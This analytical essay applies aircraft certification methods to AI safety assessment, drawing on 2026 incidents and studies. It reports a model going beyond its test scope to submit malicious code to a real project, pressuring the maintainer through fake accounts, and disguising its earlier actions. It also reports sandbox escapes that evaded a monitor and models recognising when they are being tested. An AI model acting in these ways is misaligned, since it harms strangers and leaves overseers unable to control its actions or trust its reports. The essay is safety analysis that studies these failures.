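Showing that a model *cannot* do something is also becoming harder. Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success, because it may only mean that the testers didn't ask in the right way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so they could no longer show the limits of the models' abilities. Unlike a brake pump, a model might also hold back when it is tested. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

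Even experts with inside access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

As the argument from capability weakens, a developer has to rely more on evidence about propensities and safeguards. Evidence about propensities has to come from realistic trials, such as the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Safeguards need similar testing. METR's reviewers found this the less convincing part of Anthropic's case, which is a bad sign for later, more capable models.

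Outside reviewers also have less power than an aviation authority. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The FAA also keeps manufacturers' secrets, but it can refuse to certify an aircraft if the evidence doesn't persuade it, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

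### What has a counterpart in the aircraft rules

| Kind of harm | Heading in the AI documents | Nearest aircraft rule |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't suit its stated use | Intended purpose (AI Act) | 25.1301 |
| A well-meaning user misunderstands or misapplies it | Reasonably foreseeable misuse (AI Act) | 25.1302 |
| It gives false or unreliable answers | Propensity (Code), malfunction (Bengio and colleagues) | 25.1309(a)(1) and (b) |
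| A safeguard stops working | Safety mitigation (Code) | 25.1309(b) |
| It acts on a goal its developer didn't intend | Propensity (Code), malfunction (Bengio and colleagues) | 25.1309(b) in part, as an error |
| It competently helps someone do harm | Capability (Code), malicious use (Bengio and colleagues) | None |
| Widespread ordinary use harms society | Systemic risk (Bengio and colleagues) | None |

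The comparison with aircraft works best for safeguards. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk as a result. The gap resembles the stuck selector valve in the brakes, and more frequent checks and a backup are remedies for both.

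Development assurance could treat misalignment as an error in requirements or design, but this fits only partly because it relies on equipment behaving in tests as it does in service. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, whereas no aircraft rule discussed here treats the equipment as a possible adversary.

Misuse by a capable user has no counterpart in 25.1301, 25.1302 or 25.1309. The closest is 25.1309(a)(2), the paragraph for equipment such as cabin entertainment, because it covers normal operation. But it concerns the equipment's side effects and protects only the aircraft and the people on board. When a model explains how to attack a power station, the harm comes from the answer itself and reaches people who never used the model.

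A developer can bring some misuse within failure analysis by making the refusal of harmful requests part of the model's intended function. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent has then failed, and an analyst can ask how often this happens and how much harm it would do. However, attackers search for requests that work, so a failure rate measured on ordinary users would be far too low. And if an attacker splits a project into twenty harmless-looking questions and the model answers each one correctly, the analyst would record no failure.

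Aviation deals with hostile people mostly by controlling who reaches the cockpit, through passenger screening and locked doors. The Code's suggestion that developers limit some models to vetted users is closer to those measures than to anything in the three equipment rules.

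## A general-purpose model put to the two questions

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a serious weakness in a proposed security standard. On the same day the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test. The first model did what a researcher asked, while the second went far beyond its task. An assessor who applies the two questions from aircraft certification should be able to tell these cases apart and know what evidence each requires.

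### A weakness found on request

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, meant it to stay secure against quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the American standards agency NIST, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Mythos Preview searched for an attack on HAWK. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. It reduced the expected amount of computation needed to break a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions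 remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought, which removes much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, before publishing it. No product used HAWK, and NIST makes its candidates public so that people can look for flaws in them.

### A test that went beyond its scope

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

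AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

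In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run without an internet connection. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. They separately asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

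With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still went on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

AISI suspects "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. It catalogued 15 types of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although 2026 was the actual year. The explanation is less certain than the pattern itself, because it rests largely on what the models wrote about themselves and AISI lacked detailed information about their training.

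### Stating what the model is for

An applicant might describe a general-purpose model as one that "helps users with research, writing and programming". That description is true of both episodes but useless for judging either. Saying that a cockpit display "enhances situation awareness" has the same defect.

A statement for the HAWK work could be much better:

> The model takes the published design of a cryptographic scheme, searches for attacks on it in an isolated computing environment, and reports them to the researcher who set the task. It may read published research, but it does not contact anyone else or act on any system outside the environment.

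EASA's questions for testing such a statement, which exposed the trouble with the 777's autothrottle, are also useful here. Asking what decisions the user will base on the output raises the issue of who should hear about a successful attack first. Asking what abilities the statement assumes in the user is even more useful. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to check because researchers could run it from start to finish. The same project also produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, which researchers had to check by reasoning through the argument. Mythos Preview found this attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A user without that time would have to accept the result without verifying it.

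For AISI's challenge, the question about the operating environment would have been the useful one of the two. The set-up relied on the assumption that an agent with an open connection would use it only to fetch tools. Writing that down would have given somebody a reason to ask what enforced it, and only the model's training did.

### A trial hazard assessment

The next step is a functional hazard assessment. The functions below come from the statement above, except for two that any developer would probably add.

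| Function | What could go wrong | Possible effect | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses in a design | It misses one | A standards body adopts a weak scheme | One agent dismissed the idea behind the HAWK attack as infeasible before another made it work |
| Find weaknesses in a design | It reports one that does not exist | Experts waste time, or drop a sound scheme | No case in the published HAWK and AES results |
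| Act only on permitted targets | It acts on others | Strangers lose data or control of their systems | Mythos 5 targeted a real project |
| Give an honest account of its actions | It disguises them | People intervene too late | Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Refuse harmful requests | It complies | Depends on the request | Neither episode tested this |

The exercise is useful, but the fourth step of the aircraft method, assigning a severity class, is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Acting on the wrong target has no safety effect in a sealed simulation but could be very serious on the open internet. An aircraft analyst handles such differences by assigning a class for each phase of flight, and there are only a few phases. A general-purpose model has as many settings as it has customers, so severity has to be classified for each deployment, not for the model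 as a whole.

Another problem is that multiplying the probability that a model misbehaves by the probability that a monitor misses it assumes the two failures are independent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from one of its own incidents, that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The same reasoning would then have caused both the misbehavior and the monitor's failure to catch it.

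The table also cannot include harm that occurs when every function works as intended. Suppose the model finds a weakness in a cipher that banks already use and reports it accurately to the person who asked. An analyst who considers only the loss or malfunction of functions will miss this case, although it may be the most dangerous result the model could produce. Anthropic asks how researchers should react to such a discovery and says the answer needs input from academia, government and industry.

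### Did Mythos 5 fail?

Nothing failed in the HAWK episode, however it is read. The episode concerns only the first question, whether the equipment suits its job, and the equipment suited its job very well.

The AISI episode is harder to classify. The agent was supposed to retrieve the data, and the written task arguably required it to try any available route. Anthropic calls the actions "unsanctioned" because they went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, but an important part of that scope was never written down. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 did not act as intended, but it is much less clear that it disregarded a limit, because nobody had given it the relevant one. The braking logic at Warsaw was in the same position,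 because it followed its specification but failed the people who relied on it.

Under the FAA's wording, errors alone can cause a failure condition. AISI made at least two errors, the misconfigured prompts and the missing limit. An analyst could therefore record the attack on the project as a failure condition without deciding whether the model had failed.

That is enough to list the event, but not to estimate how often it happens. Calculating a rate requires somebody to decide which runs count as failures. In the replays, sixteen pieces of evidence about the maintainer did not stop Mythos 5 in any of 25 runs, while an explicit instruction stopped it in 22 of 25. The other three are failures by any definition, because the model broke a limit stated in its context. So "failure" does have a meaning for a general-purpose model once somebody states a limit, and stating it also seems to prevent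 most of the harm. The sample is small, and 3 failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rate in ordinary use could also be different, because such limits normally appear in the instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work.

### Behaviour documents as specifications

Nobody can list every limit in every prompt. But developers publish documents on how their models should behave in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic released in January 2026. If these count as specifications, they could supply the limits that a user leaves out.

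This works quite well for honesty. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should almost never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty", even though AISI's prompt did not forbid them. An assessor applying the constitution would count that run as a failure without needing to read AISI's prompt.

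It works less well where the right action depends on the circumstances. The constitution contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement. The same mathematics may be used to find a flaw in a candidate cipher, which is a service to the public, or to find one in a bank's system for a thief, which is a crime. Two competent assessors could read the constitution and disagree about a request that falls between these cases. An aircraft requirement that left so much open would probably fail review.

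A behaviour document does not help an assessor judge suitability, and neither do the principles of behaviour that the Code of Practice requires developers to report. The developer can also revise the document, so an assessor would need to choose one version and keep to it, as aircraft authorities do with the rules for a project. Even so, a behaviour document seems usable as a set of default limits, to which each deployment adds its own statement of function.

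### Starting from unsafe actions

STPA, the MIT method that does not begin with failures, suits a system whose specification is incomplete. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company, listed unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could arise. The analysis identified causes that a less structured approach might miss, and Mylius suggested using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations. Because the scenario was hypothetical, the analysis could not show whether STPA would have predicted a real incident.

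AISI's incident suggests what STPA might have found. The testers controlled the agent, and the agent could act on the outside world. Granting open internet access was an unsafe control action if nobody could see and stop what the agent did with it, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic afterwards. The testers and the agent were also both working from false information. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and Mythos 5 treated real people as part of the exercise. An analyst could find all of this without deciding whether the model malfunctioned. However, STPA does not estimate how often losses will occur, and someone must still decide which losses are unacceptable.

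### Ability and restraint

The best argument for separate assessments is that a model that lacks an ability and a model that declines to use it can produce the same test result. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also examined the reasons models gave for stopping short.

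| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
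| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but an assessor should view them quite differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

A later AISI test separates the two properties within one experiment. Researchers asked models to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time. Multiplying the share of runs in which it tried by that success rate gives a rough overall rate of 16%, but a developer could learn little from that figure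 about what to fix. If users can talk the model out of refusing, its high refusal rate offers less protection and the 45% becomes the more relevant figure.

The remedies also differ. Mythos Preview needed no repair after the HAWK result, and the sensible precautions were careful disclosure and control over who could use the model. After its own incident, AISI restricted internet access, built live monitoring and added checks that tasks could be solved as intended.

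Evidence about what a model can do is more mature than evidence about whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. UK AISI considers the second kind significantly harder to obtain.

### A model without a fixed function

One objection is that the statement of function above describes only one of Mythos Preview's many uses. Two earlier papers discussed this problem in different ways.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI policy assumed that the products worked. Their opening example was a Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. They wanted regulators to ask first whether a system could do what its seller claimed, which is close to the question in 25.1301. Their argument is now weaker as a reason for general suspicion of AI, because the HAWK result shows that the model works. It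 is still a strong reason to demand evidence for each claimed use, since success at cryptography does not show that the same model can detect fraud.

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined domain, because risk depends on where and how people use the model. The hazard assessment above supports this, since it could not include a severity column.

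The natural reply is to approve uses instead of models. Aviation does something similar with engines, which have their own type certificates but must still suit the aircraft they power. A developer could publish general evidence about a model, and each organisation using the model for something consequential would supply a statement of function, a domain and a hazard assessment for that use. AISI does this on a small scale in its own tests, where internet access now requires justification each time and is no longer the default.

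More recent work supports judging AI where it is used. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) criticises assurance for almost always examining a model's outputs, with little attention to their effects on people. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings, and that competition between companies discourages thorough evaluation.

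Approving a model separately for each use has two serious weaknesses. It would be expensive, so authorities would have to reserve it for uses where mistakes could do serious damage, and identify those uses in advance. It also depends on keeping the model to its approved use. A hospital could approve a model for summarising patient notes, but staff could still ask it about drug doses unless the software restricted what they could type. Limits on tools, data and network access are easier to enforce than limits on conversation, so the approach is more convincing for agents with a defined job than for an assistant open to all questions.

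### Hostile users and late discoveries

Approving uses does not stop people who never apply for approval. The HAWK project shows how low the barrier to misuse could be, because the person directing the model was not a specialist and most of the cost was computing time. A hostile group with $100,000 and unrestricted access to the model might have done the same and kept it secret. The objection is partly right, because the aircraft rules assume an honest crew. The best available answer is to assess misuse separately, starting from what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and to make access depend on the result.

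Abilities discovered after approval are an easier problem. Anthropic writes that within a year language models went from being unable to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Part of the difficulty lies in testing, because an assessor who accepts a model's first answer may wrongly record that it lacks an ability. When researchers first asked Mythos Preview to work on AES, it declined on the grounds that improvement was impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting, it found an attack on the weakened cipher 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

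In aviation, new information is a reason to reopen an assessment, and AI developers can do the same. Noticing that an old judgement needs revisiting is harder. AISI says it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. Boeing made a similar mistake when it gave MCAS more authority over the stabiliser but kept the assumptions about pilots that it had made for the weaker version.

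### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a brake on a test rig, a model may behave differently when it is being measured, and this is probably the deepest difficulty for any method that relies on testing. Apollo Research (2026) argues that awareness of being evaluated undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that this effect becomes harder to detect as models improve.

The newer Anthropic models in the table above attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In 96% of runs in another pre-release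 test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网 reports.

The distortion could be large. Suppose, for example, that a model recognises a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in half of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. In service, where the model would seldom suspect a test, the rate would be close to 50%. Real models are unlikely to be so clear-cut, and a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it. But an assessor who sees only the 2% cannot rule out a distortion this large.

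Suspicion can also inflate a result. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case its 32% overstates how often it would attack if it believed the results were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person. Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic, or study what models do in ordinary use, where such suspicions appear to be rare. OpenAI found signs of them in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

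Evaluators could also read a model's reasoning to find the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, but this solution is less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning may also be able to suspect a test without mentioning it.

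The most robust response is to depend less on the model's behaviour. AISI itself concluded that containment should not rely on a model's compliance with its boundaries. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a stranger's project, however it interprets its situation. Restricting access also makes agents less useful, since many of the jobs people want them to do require the access that makes them dangerous.

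### Comparing the rates with aircraft targets

Measured rates of misbehaviour look alarming next to the failure-rate targets for aircraft. In the simulated security challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. Even the 1% rate is ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure.

The two numbers measure different things. The aircraft target is an average over all flight hours, most of them uneventful. The simulated challenges were designed to test for this behaviour, so the rates describe how models act in such situations and do not account for how often the situations arise. An attempt to deliver malicious code is also usually much less serious than losing an aircraft, so the targets for less severe conditions would be a fairer comparison.

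To convert one into the other, an assessor would need to know how often real work presents a similar opportunity. Suppose that a run lasts ten hours and that 1 run in 1,000 does. Opus 5's rate would then be

0.01 × 0.001 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

and Mythos 5's would be 6 × 10⁻⁵. If 1 run in 10 presents the opportunity, both figures are a hundred times higher. Nobody has published a good estimate of that fraction, so the tests are better for ranking models than for setting them against an aircraft target.

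Anthropic's search for incidents like AISI's shows how much an incident rate depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per transcript. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases in all, or 8 × 10⁻⁹ per transcript. The second rate looks close to acceptable for an airliner only because most of those transcripts gave the model little or no chance to do anything similar.

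Small samples add uncertainty. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 simulated runs, and dividing three by the number of trials gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate. But the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each, so they were not fully independent, and a limit nearer 3% is safer. UK AISI's original 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

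Better figures would require developers to record how often their models meet a risky situation as well as how often they misbehave in one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that these counts may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected them from the start. Airlines routinely log flight hours, but for agents, someone would have to decide before release to log how many runs had open internet access and in how many of those the task turned out to be impossible.
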